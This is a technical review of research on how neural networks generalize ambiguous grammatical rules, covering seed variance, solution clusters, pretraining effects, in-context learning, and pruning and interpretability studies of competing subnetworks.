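Researchers can't easily control which sentences in natural text support a rule, but they can look for those sentences afterwards. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small transformers on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preferences would change if one training sentence counted slightly more. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern itself and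 took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text.

The researchers then removed these sentences and trained the models again from the same initial weights. In all 15 cases, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for a different pattern had almost no effect, so the chosen sentences were not just useful for grammar in general. They also tended to share part of the relevant structure, much as the copied statements do in question formation.

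The largest losses were mostly on patterns that the models had barely learned, where small changes in the text may have shifted a weak preference. Dai and colleagues also used hand-written filters to set aside direct examples, and the filters may have missed some. Still, the retraining shows that sentences that look irrelevant to a rule can affect whether a model follows it.

Such evidence may not carry over well from one language to another. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, first trained transformers on one language and then on English text from which they had removed sentences that support hierarchical agreement, including deeply nested sentences and those with a noun between the subject and its verb. When the first language was also English, keeping such sentences in the first stage raised accuracy on an English agreement test from 56.0% to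 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain was 1.7 points with German, 1.0 with Russian and 0.5 with Japanese. Even the gain from English disappeared when the researchers gave its words different codes in the two stages, so the models had carried over knowledge tied more to particular words than to phrase structure in general.

### Same data, different seeds

Differences between seeds also appear when nobody designed the training data to be ambiguous. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT (trained the existing model further) 100 times on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started with the same BERT weights and used the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer that gives the answer.

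On new examples of the usual kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in structure. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words occur would classify the second sentence as implied by the first. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%.

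The seed mattered only for some kinds of sentence. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", all 100 models wrongly accepted "The senators helped the managers" at least 96% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima, sets of weights from which no small change lowers the loss, and that training can end in any of them. On this view, the models reach similar losses but handle unusual sentences differently. As remedies, the researchers propose a stronger inductive bias and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. The experiments with tree networks and with varied copies show that each remedy can work on question formation.

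*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found the same contrast in speech recognition. Its model's word error rate differed across six seeds by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, and by 8.57 points on a different collection. All the runs started from the same weights, and further runs suggested that the order of the training data caused most of the variation. The seed can also affect which goal a system learns from rewards.

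### Clusters of solutions

If training can end in many minima, the results might be spread evenly between good and bad. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the 100 models from the inference experiment fell into two groups instead. For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they tested the blends in between:

$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

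If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.9, a barrier of 0.5 separates them. Without a barrier, the two models lie in the same basin, a region where the loss stays low along the straight line between them. The researchers grouped the models by the largest barrier on any part of the line, which they calculated from ordinary examples, without the specially designed test pairs.

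One group contained 12 models that seemed to treat sentences as unordered collections of words. On pairs with the same words but a different meaning, they scored 9.6% on average, against 30.1% for the larger group. The larger group was more sensitive to phrase structure, but it also used that structure for shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies every clause inside it. Neither group had learned a sound general rule. The groups also differed slightly on ordinary examples, at 83.9% and 84.4%, so their strategies did not fit the training task equally well.

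To test whether models in the worse group only needed more training, the researchers fine-tuned another 100 models to recognize questions with the same meaning, and again found two groups. As training continued, models near the boundary sometimes moved towards the better group, but those near the centre of either group moved further in. Longer training can therefore make some networks change rules late and entrench the existing rule in others.

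Not all language models form these clusters. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for much longer. These models also did better on the misleading pairs. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 BERT models fell outside the main group, and it generalized better than the others.

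Bracket sequences give a cleaner example, because two rules fit the training data equally well. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to accept sequences such as "(())" and reject others. One rule accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. The rules give different results only on sequences such as "())(", and the training set had none.

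Most of the networks fell into one of two clusters, one for each rule. But a third group accepted any unfamiliar sequence that began with an opening bracket. These networks were at least 99% accurate on the training data, where this shortcut would have given many wrong answers, so they used it only on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues think the shortcut was left over from early training. All the networks in this group had one layer and no weight decay. Weight decay made the networks more consistent, but it favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in those with two.

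### What an average hides

When results form clusters, an average over seeds can describe a network that doesn't exist. Suppose that ten seeds produce five networks with the hierarchical rule and five with the linear rule:

$$\frac{5\times100\%+5\times0\%}{10}=50\%.$$

The ten networks average 50%, but each gets either all or none of the questions right. Ten networks that chose between the two auxiliaries at random for each question would also average 50%, but on 10,000 questions each would score very close to that average. The standard deviation is 50 percentage points in the first group and would be about half a point in the second. Seeing a network from the first group form one disputed question is enough to predict how it will form the rest, while in the second group one answer doesn't help predict the next.

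A study with only a few seeds can miss the split. If each run is equally likely to end with either rule, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time, and five runs one time in 16. An average such as the 76% that Ahuja and colleagues report for language models on English questions is ambiguous without the individual scores. Five networks could produce it by each scoring 76%, or by three scoring 100% and two scoring 40%.

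### How scale changes the odds

Larger models sometimes acquire an ability quite suddenly, after smaller ones have shown no sign of it. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or result from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that a gradual change in the odds of success can cause them. If a share $p$ of runs succeeds, the average score is

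$$\bar a=p\,a_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,a_{\text{failure}}.$$

As models grow, $p$ may rise smoothly from 0.2 to 0.8. But someone who trains one model of each size will see a failure at one size and a success at the next, which looks like a sudden jump.

To test this, the team trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and evaluated them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful cluster and an unsuccessful one. Successful runs first appeared quite abruptly, when the networks reached three layers. As the networks grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The minimum size for learning the task was therefore smaller than the size at which a typical run succeeded.

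In a counting task, wider networks sometimes had a lower average score, even though the successful runs kept improving. In the formula, a drop in the share of successful runs can outweigh their higher scores. For example, if that share falls from 80% to 50% while the successful runs' average score rises from 70% to 90%, and failures score zero, the overall average falls from 56% to 45%.

Zhao and colleagues also studied question formation, using 80 seeds and 600,000 training steps, twice as many as Qin and colleagues. When 90% of the copied statements were centre-embedded, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The average score therefore describes the smaller networks well, since they had not fully learned either rule, but not the larger ones. In this experiment, adding layers made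 each network follow one rule more consistently but also increased the differences between networks.

Changing the mixture of copies affected the odds in a similar way. When the share of centre-embedded copies reached 10%, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80%, but some seeds still scored 0%, and some did so even when all the copies were centre-embedded. The team suggests these copies may not have been varied enough. The right-branching questions that remain in every training set may also have contributed.

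The split also appeared in the networks' losses, which vary continuously, so it was not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. Such differences between seeds may be especially large near the limit of what a network can learn. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), generative networks had to learn rules about whether groups of bits contain an even or odd number of ones. Different seeds learned the rule for groups of four at almost the same time, but only one of three runs of one network type learned it for groups of six, even with 65,536 training examples.

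Fully training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs with the 0.5-billion-weight version fell into two clusters. One scored near 0% because its models did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With 1.5 billion weights, every run scored around 25% or higher. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether the model had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

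These models also shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show how much separate pretraining runs would differ. Developers usually train a large model only once, so they see only one of the possible outcomes. Researchers still disagree about how much chance affects the result at that scale.

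## What pretraining adds

Most of the networks in the grammar experiments started from random weights. Current language models are first pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples, such as questions or samples of good conduct. Even if those examples fit more than one rule, the network may already represent subjects, main verbs and relative clauses.

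For an ideal Bayesian learner, the result of the first stage becomes the prior for the second. Write $T$ for the pretraining text and $D$ for ambiguous fine-tuning data. The hierarchical rule $h$ and the linear rule $l$ give $D$ the same probability, so

$$\frac{p(h\mid T,D)}{p(l\mid T,D)}=\frac{p(h\mid T)}{p(l\mid T)}.$$

Any preference therefore has to come from the text or from the learner's prior bias. But transformers are not ideal Bayesian learners, so only experiments can show whether ordinary text moves them towards the hierarchical rule.

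### The same questions with and without pretraining

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, fine-tuned four pretrained transformers on questions and passives. T5 and BART were pretrained on English text, and mT5 and mBART on text in many languages. All four had learned to restore missing words in damaged passages. The team fine-tuned them on the same sequence-to-sequence objective with which Petty and Frank's small transformers had learned the linear rule.

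The fine-tuning data followed the design of McCoy and colleagues. The team also trained one-layer LSTMs and transformers from random weights on the same data. All the networks did well on test sentences like those in training. The table shows how often they moved the correct auxiliary or object to the front in sentences where the possible rules give different results.

| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
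|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

T5 and mT5 also got most whole sentences right, except in German passives, so their success did not depend on scoring only one word. The BART models made more mistakes outside the scored word.

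The pretrained networks were also much larger and deeper than the others. To separate the effects of size and pretraining, Mueller and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the networks for up to 500 passes through the data. No network ever scored above 50% on any of the tasks, and almost none of the complete outputs were right. These networks did not follow the linear rule consistently either. The team suspects that a network of this size would need far more examples to settle on any rule without pretraining.

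Perhaps the pretraining text simply contained the answer. The team searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining text for statements that stood next to the matching question. They found 13 such pairs, and all 13 fitted both rules. About 0.45% of the sentences had an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject. If such clauses are equally common in statement-question pairs, the 3.78 billion English sentences that mT5 saw would contain about

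$$3.78\times10^{9}\times(1.1\times10^{-7})\times(4.5\times10^{-3})\approx 2$$

disambiguating pairs.

This estimate leaves out questions that appear without a matching statement. "Could the girl who has lost her ticket come to the desk?" also shows what a correct question looks like, and mT5 has probably seen many like it. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, but they doubt that the networks were just imitating familiar questions, because some of the networks' errors were ungrammatical, such as putting the main auxiliary at the front and also leaving it in its old place.

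After mT5 was fine-tuned on English passives, it moved the right noun phrase in German sentences too. But it left out the new case endings and the final verb that a German passive needs, and it inserted the English words *was* and *by*. It seems to have learned a series of steps from the English examples and applied them to phrases it could already identify in German.

### Depth and the kind of text

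In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) asked which features of a network and its pretraining text produce this bias. They first compared T5 models all trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding layers helped more than widening them. The fitted line of accuracy against number of weights was nearly three times as steep when the extra weights came from more layers as when they came from wider feedforward steps.

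They then pretrained their own networks on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia, which contain a similar number of sentences. The speech came from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. After fine-tuning on ambiguous questions, the networks began the disambiguating questions with the main auxiliary this often:

| Layers in the encoder and in the decoder | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
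|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

With eight layers on each side, the networks needed about 100 million words of general web text, or about a billion words of Wikipedia, to score above 50%. Simple English Wikipedia, which uses shorter sentences and fewer different words, was as effective as web text. But adding the speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text did not improve the results. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a network might have to learn from the simpler text first, but they did not test this.

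They fine-tuned each network five times but pretrained each design only once, so chance during pretraining may account for some of the smaller differences. The advantage of simple language is surprising because Qin and colleagues found that complex, centre-embedded sentences teach the hierarchical rule. The two stages may have taught different things. Pretraining on simple text may be enough for a network to learn what nouns and verbs are and how they agree, while the centre-embedded sentences it copied during fine-tuning may have taught it the hierarchical rule.

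### Representing a feature and preferring it

A network that can recognize the main verb won't necessarily use it when an easier cue is available. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured recognition and use separately in RoBERTa. They pretrained 12 versions, each on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published model, which learned from about 30 billion.

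They fine-tuned these models to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in *-ing* and contained the word *the*, while sentences in the second class had neither property. A model could therefore sort them by the verb form, a linguistic feature, or by the presence of *the*, a surface feature. The test sentences had only one of the two properties. They created 20 such tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features.

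Before comparing preferences, the researchers checked that each model could learn each feature when the training data fit only that feature. Most models could, including some pretrained on only 1 million words, although two of the linguistic features required about 100 million. But on the ambiguous tasks, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface features. Only the published RoBERTa often used the linguistic features, and it still used the surface ones much of the time.

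Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training examples with disambiguating ones that supported the linguistic feature. The more text a model was pretrained on, the fewer of these examples it needed to adopt that feature.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of disambiguating examples needed to prefer the linguistic feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
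| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | little or none |

Each training set had 10,000 examples, so 0.1% is ten sentences. Pretraining on more text therefore made the models much more responsive to a small amount of evidence, even when it did not reverse their preference on fully ambiguous data.

The preference also depended on which features were competing. Most models used a linguistic feature rather than sentence length, but they had difficulty ignoring whether a sentence was in title case. The published RoBERTa usually ignored the word *the*, even though that word predicted the class perfectly. This model had also trained on news and other web pages, while the smaller versions had trained only on Wikipedia and books, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

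Later models have made the shift with less text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. In its first year, 2023, the winner in the 100-million-word category showed a weak preference for linguistic features on Warstadt and colleagues' test. Its design lets each layer use the outputs of all earlier layers. Most entries still preferred surface features, including the winner in the 10-million-word category. The amount of text needed depends partly on the model, although that first contest also let entrants train on the same text as many times as they liked.

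### A child's amount of text

By most estimates, a five-year-old has heard between 10 and 50 million words. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and LSTMs, with ten seeds for each, to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of speech to children. They then gave the networks six possible questions for each statement, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". For this statement, each question began with "has" or "did" and left out the first auxiliary ("has"), the main one ("did") or neither from its original place.

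The correct version, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice. The networks most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but leaves out the main one. Transformers chose a version that depended solely on phrase structure 27% of the time, even counting versions that repeated the main auxiliary.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs based on questions in the transcripts. The networks almost always chose the right first word for new questions from the same source. On disambiguating sentences, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Pretraining on next-word prediction made LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and transformers less hierarchical.

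Often neither the linear nor the hierarchical rule described what the networks did. With some pairs of auxiliaries, a transformer usually began the question with the first one in the statement. With other pairs, it usually began with the same word regardless of that word's position in the statement, and with others it used an auxiliary that was not in the statement. An experiment that tests only for the two rules can miss behavior tied to particular words.

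Mueller and Linzen's networks learned the hierarchical rule after pretraining on a similar collection of speech. These networks had more layers, were pretrained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and were later trained on 100,000 artificial examples, including centre-embedded sentences to copy. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, we can't tell which difference was decisive. They do show that pretraining on the same kind of text can produce different biases, depending on the model or its later training.

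In February 2026, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues published *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, for which they trained language models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, covering the range of a young child's experience with language. About three quarters of the words came from transcribed speech and the rest from simple writing. The researchers also trained models on a 100-million-word set and on matching amounts of Wikipedia text, and they did not fine-tune any of the models. For each test item, they checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, such as "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", than to an ungrammatical one, such as "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" Guessing would give 50%.

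| Words of training text | Transformers on questions, speech and simple writing | Transformers on questions, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55% | 61% |
| 30 million | 53% | 59% |
| 50 million | 54% | 59% |
| 100 million | 52% | 60% |

More text didn't help with questions at this scale, but it did help with other constructions. One set of items tested which positions in a sentence a question word can be moved from. English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Transformers trained on 10 million words of speech and simple writing scored 68% on these items, and those trained on 100 million words scored 82%. On items testing which noun *himself* or *herself* can refer to, scores rose from 53% to 73%.

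Yang and colleagues' scores show that Wikipedia was better than child-like text for questions at every size, although they write that child-like text was better for questions too. Bazin and colleagues find no consistent benefit from speech to children across the studies they review. In one of these studies, models trained on 4.3 million words of such speech scored the same as models trained on Wikipedia on a broad grammar test.

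The 2026 experiment also bears on the dispute between Pullum and Scholz and their critics about how often children hear disambiguating questions. Yang and colleagues removed all the sentences they had identified as direct evidence for the correct rules, including the evidence about questions, which made up roughly 0.2% of the text. Models trained on 10 million words scored 56% on questions without this evidence and 55% with it. Removing it made little difference, but the models had barely learned the rule either way, so the result doesn't show that indirect evidence is enough.

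Children seem to improve much faster. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, the younger group formed 38% of the questions correctly and the older group 80%. But the children had to produce the questions themselves, so their scores aren't directly comparable with a model's choice between two sentences. Language models do well on the test with enough scale. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79% on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every construction.

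### Brackets before text

If pretraining can supply a bias, the data may not have to be human language. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) proposes an earlier stage, "pre-pretraining", on a formal language, which is an artificial set of strings defined by exact rules. Training on nested symbols could prepare a network for the nested phrases in human language.

Yang and colleagues tested this with sequences of brackets from a shuffled Dyck language. In an ordinary Dyck language, every opening bracket has a matching closing one and the pairs nest, as in "([])". In the shuffled version, pairs of different types may also cross, as in "([)]". The researchers trained a small transformer on these sequences for 2,000 steps, then on 10 million words of child-like text.

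They compared this with two other ways of adding a bias. One used parses to guide the network's attention during training. The other imitated a child's short memory by lowering the attention score of a word $d$ positions back by $d\times0.6^{t}$ during pass $t$ through the data. The score of a word five positions back drops by 3 when $t=1$ but by only 0.03 when $t=10$, so the network can gradually attend to more distant words.

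Guidance from parses gave the best results on broad grammar tests and helped most with questions. Combining brackets with the memory limit helped mainly with the rules for where question words can come from. Across all the constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate, the methods differed only slightly and inconsistently. Practice with brackets therefore doesn't produce a general preference for phrase structure at this scale. Copying nested formulas also didn't help in Yedetore and Kim's earlier experiments.

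### Choosing a rule from examples in a prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. These examples can fit several rules, just as a training set can, and which rule the model follows then depends entirely on its earlier training. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave ten models up to eight ambiguous examples of question formation or tense inflection, followed by a new sentence.

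Most of the models did well on new sentences of the same kind, but their accuracy on disambiguating sentences varied widely. Size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion weights, did significantly better on questions than Llama 2, with 70 billion. Code-davinci-002, which had learned from a large amount of program code, was the best of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that code helps because it contains nested structures and requires a model to track things over long distances. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 with 500 billion more tokens of training, and the one they tested had also been trained to follow instructions. They also found that a GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback did worse than similar models without it on sentences that distinguish between the rules.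 They call this finding preliminary and say it needs testing across more architectures and model sizes.

Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help. In one version of the prompt, the examples identified the subject and main verb phrase before giving the answer. On questions, this tended to raise accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence but not on disambiguating ones.

The team also used the inference test on which 100 copies of BERT had differed widely. On pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, written reasoning lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 68% to 51%, but raised CodeLlama's from 69% to 79%. A developer who checks a prompt only on familiar examples could easily choose one that makes the model rely more on shortcuts. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

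### Separate components for two kinds of grammar

Pretraining also seems to give large models partly separate mechanisms for phrase structure and word order. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They wrote 18 small grammars with English, Italian or Japanese words. Half followed the normal structure of the language, and the rest used rules about position that no human language has, such as making *doesn't* the fifth word, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter".

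The models saw ten sentences marked as right or wrong under one grammar and then had to judge another. To find the components that mattered, the researchers compared each test sentence with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and let $z$ be the value of a single number in the output of an attention or feedforward step. If that number is $z'$ for the other sentence, its estimated effect on the answer is

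$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\,(z'-z).$$

If $m$ rises by 0.4 for each unit of $z$, and $z$ goes from 1 to 3, the estimated effect is 0.8. This method takes only a few runs of the model, whereas testing every number separately would take one run per number.

For each grammar, the researchers selected the 1% of components with the largest effects. Two hierarchical grammars shared many more of these components than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did. Replacing the hierarchical components' values with their averages lowered accuracy on hierarchical grammars more than replacing those of an equal number of linear components, and the reverse held for linear grammars. Replacing random components had a smaller effect. In English and Italian, the separation was clear for four of the models but not for Llama 2 or the smallest model. In Japanese, it appeared only sometimes.

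The hierarchical sentences were also the kind found in training text, so the components might have responded to familiarity instead of structure. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore replaced all the English words with invented ones. The models' judgements became less accurate, but the hierarchical grammars still shared many components with their English versions. Disabling the components found with real English also lowered accuracy on hierarchical sentences made of invented words.

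In this experiment, the examples in each prompt fitted only one grammar. The results show that a pretrained model can use different components for different kinds of rule, but they don't show which components it would use if the examples fitted both kinds.

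## Competing rules inside one network

In small transformers trained on ambiguous questions, Ahuja and colleagues looked for separate components that carry out each rule.

### Switching attention heads off

They used pruning, which removes components from a trained network to see what the rest can do alone. Their language model for questions has six layers with eight attention heads each, or 48 heads in all. The team gave every head a gate, a number that multiplies the head's output. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. A second round of training then adjusts the gates while the network's own weights stay fixed. In simplified form, it lowers

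$$\log\frac{1}{p_g(a)}+\lambda\sum_{h=1}^{48}g_h,$$

where $g_h$ is the gate of head $h$ and $p_g(a)$ is the probability that the gated network gives to the correct auxiliary $a$ at the start of the question. The second term adds a cost for every open gate, so heads that contribute little get switched off. To avoid a hard choice between 0 and 1, each gate takes random values in that range during pruning, and training shifts the odds. By the end, every gate is fully open or fully closed.

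Which heads survive pruning depends on the examples used. The team pruned a network in three ways after 15,000 training steps, when its generalization accuracy was 30%.

| What the pruning rewards | Generalization accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Right answers on the ambiguous training data | 23% |
| Right answers on 100 disambiguating questions | 100% |
| Right answers on the training data and wrong ones on 100 disambiguating questions | 0% |

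The first method pruned about 80% of the heads without lowering in-distribution accuracy. The other two found one subnetwork that follows the hierarchical rule and another that follows the linear rule, both of which fit the training data. Each subnetwork could apply its rule consistently, although the full network's score of 30% suggests that it did not reliably follow either.

To find out when these subnetworks form, the team pruned copies of the network saved every 1,000 steps. A linear subnetwork appeared after about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Apart from some early interruptions, pruning found both for the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. The late shift therefore seems to change which rule dominates, long after both subnetworks have formed. In the circuit-efficiency account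 of grokking, training weakens the less efficient circuit, but here the linear subnetwork remained to the end of training. Pruning gave similar results for tense inflection and simple agreement.

### Did pruning find the rules or build them?

The 48 gates allow $2^{48}$ possible subnetworks, about 280 trillion, so a search might assemble a rule that the network had never learned. As a first check, Ahuja and colleagues pruned networks with random weights, and all three methods failed to find such a rule.

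They also pruned the network trained with 10,000 extra disambiguating examples, which followed the hierarchical rule perfectly. This time they could not find a linear subnetwork. They tried 128 combinations of pruning settings, and the lowest generalization accuracy was 25%, which is chance. When the extra examples supported the linear rule instead, they could not find a hierarchical subnetwork. Pruning sometimes raised generalization accuracy, but only by ruining accuracy on familiar questions.

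These controls suggest that a network keeps subnetworks for both rules because both rules fit all its training data. They are weaker evidence that the full network uses each subnetwork as a unit, since pruning could still combine parts that normally have other functions.

Networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer gave the same results as those with 8. With one head per layer, pruning on average found neither subnetwork across five seeds, even though the full networks averaged about 70% generalization accuracy, versus 60% with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues don't explain this. Six gates allow only 64 subnetworks, so each head may contribute to both rules, leaving pruning unable to separate them.

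### Rules that share parts

Even in larger networks, two subnetworks may share attention heads. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for such overlap in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. They pruned the same model 12 times with different random seeds, removing half of its components each time. On ordinary examples, all 12 subnetworks came within about three percentage points of the full model's accuracy. But on pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their accuracy ranged from 4% to 50%.

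Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including much smaller ones that relied entirely on shortcuts, and were already present before the model began to generalize. Bhaskar and colleagues also measured the smallest subnetwork that could match the full model on the misleading pairs. Its size grew sharply as accuracy rose, whereas it should have fallen if the model had switched from a large shortcut circuit to a small general one. They conclude that BERT first learns a core of simple heads and then adds others that build on their output.

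Four of the nine heads link words that appear in both sentences. These links help a model that only checks for shared words, but they can also help a model notice that the subject and object have been swapped. Switching off three of the nine heads lowered accuracy on pairs with a swapped subject and object from 86.7% to 3.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. Removing heads that support a shortcut can therefore make a model rely on it more.

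This is consistent with the results on questions, because BERT was pretrained and the shortcut did not fit every training example. But it means that "competing subnetworks" aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, so training can't necessarily discard one of them.

### Predicting the rule from familiar inputs

We can't determine which rule a whole network will use by finding a hierarchical subnetwork in it, since the network at step 9,000 contained one and scored 5%. Searching for the subnetwork also required disambiguating questions. Li and colleagues asked whether they could infer a network's rule from its attention on familiar inputs, before it receives any disambiguating input. They studied their 270 bracket transformers, which could learn either to count or to check nesting, and 79 language models for question formation that differed essentially only in their random seeds.

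For brackets, Li and colleagues looked for positions where the sequence so far has more closing brackets than opening ones, such as the third bracket in "())(". They called each such position a violation, because it means that the brackets don't nest properly. A head tracks violations if, when the network gives its answer, some threshold on the head's attention separates all the violations from all the other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar sequences that contained both kinds of position.

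A network can count without tracking violations. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar, badly nested sequences. The absence of a hierarchical head predicted behavior less reliably, because about a third of the networks that rejected most of these sequences lacked one.

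In the question models, the team looked for a head in the first three layers that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 79 models, 59 had a head that did this on at least 80% of familiar questions. The reported success rates imply that about 45 of these 59 favoured the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the other 20. Predicting each model's rule from whether it had such a head would be right for 57 models, while always guessing "hierarchical" would be right for 53.

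This head may be a weaker clue because the main auxiliary is also the first one in every training question, so attention to it fits both rules. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a translation model. If every man in the data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, a neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. An interpretation based on inputs like those in training can therefore leave open which rule the model learned.

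Li and colleagues also tested their predictors on bracket networks they had not used for fitting. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen network with the nesting rule above one without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Random split of the networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
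| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the team had already seen networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best predictions. They were almost useless for networks with new settings, where attention still helped. The general statistics, such as how much attention goes to the end of the sequence, worked without a definition of a violation. On the question models, the head scored 0.76 and the statistics scored 0.72.

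### Heads that predict a rule without producing it

A head could predict the nesting rule because it carries out part of that rule, or because the two tend to develop together. To test which, Li and colleagues made every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions, which removed any tracking of violations.

The effect of flattening attention depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Some heads always give more attention to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change. Other heads favour violations only when the final position is also a violation, and otherwise favour non-violations. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after the change, so the heads had been interfering with the rule even though their presence predicted its use. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern.

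This reversal applies to heads sorted by their behaviour on unfamiliar sequences. A quarter of the heads that seemed to be of the second kind on familiar sequences switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the team sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar sequences, switching off either kind tended to weaken the nesting rule. A head's role on familiar sequences therefore does not reliably predict its role on unfamiliar ones.

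Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but often changed accuracy on unfamiliar ones a great deal, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but fail on others. If so, when switching off a component has no visible effect on ordinary test data, that is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

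In the question models, switching off the predictive heads changed the average generalization score by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models still answered every familiar question correctly. Although the presence of these heads helped predict the hierarchical rule, they did not measurably support or suppress it.

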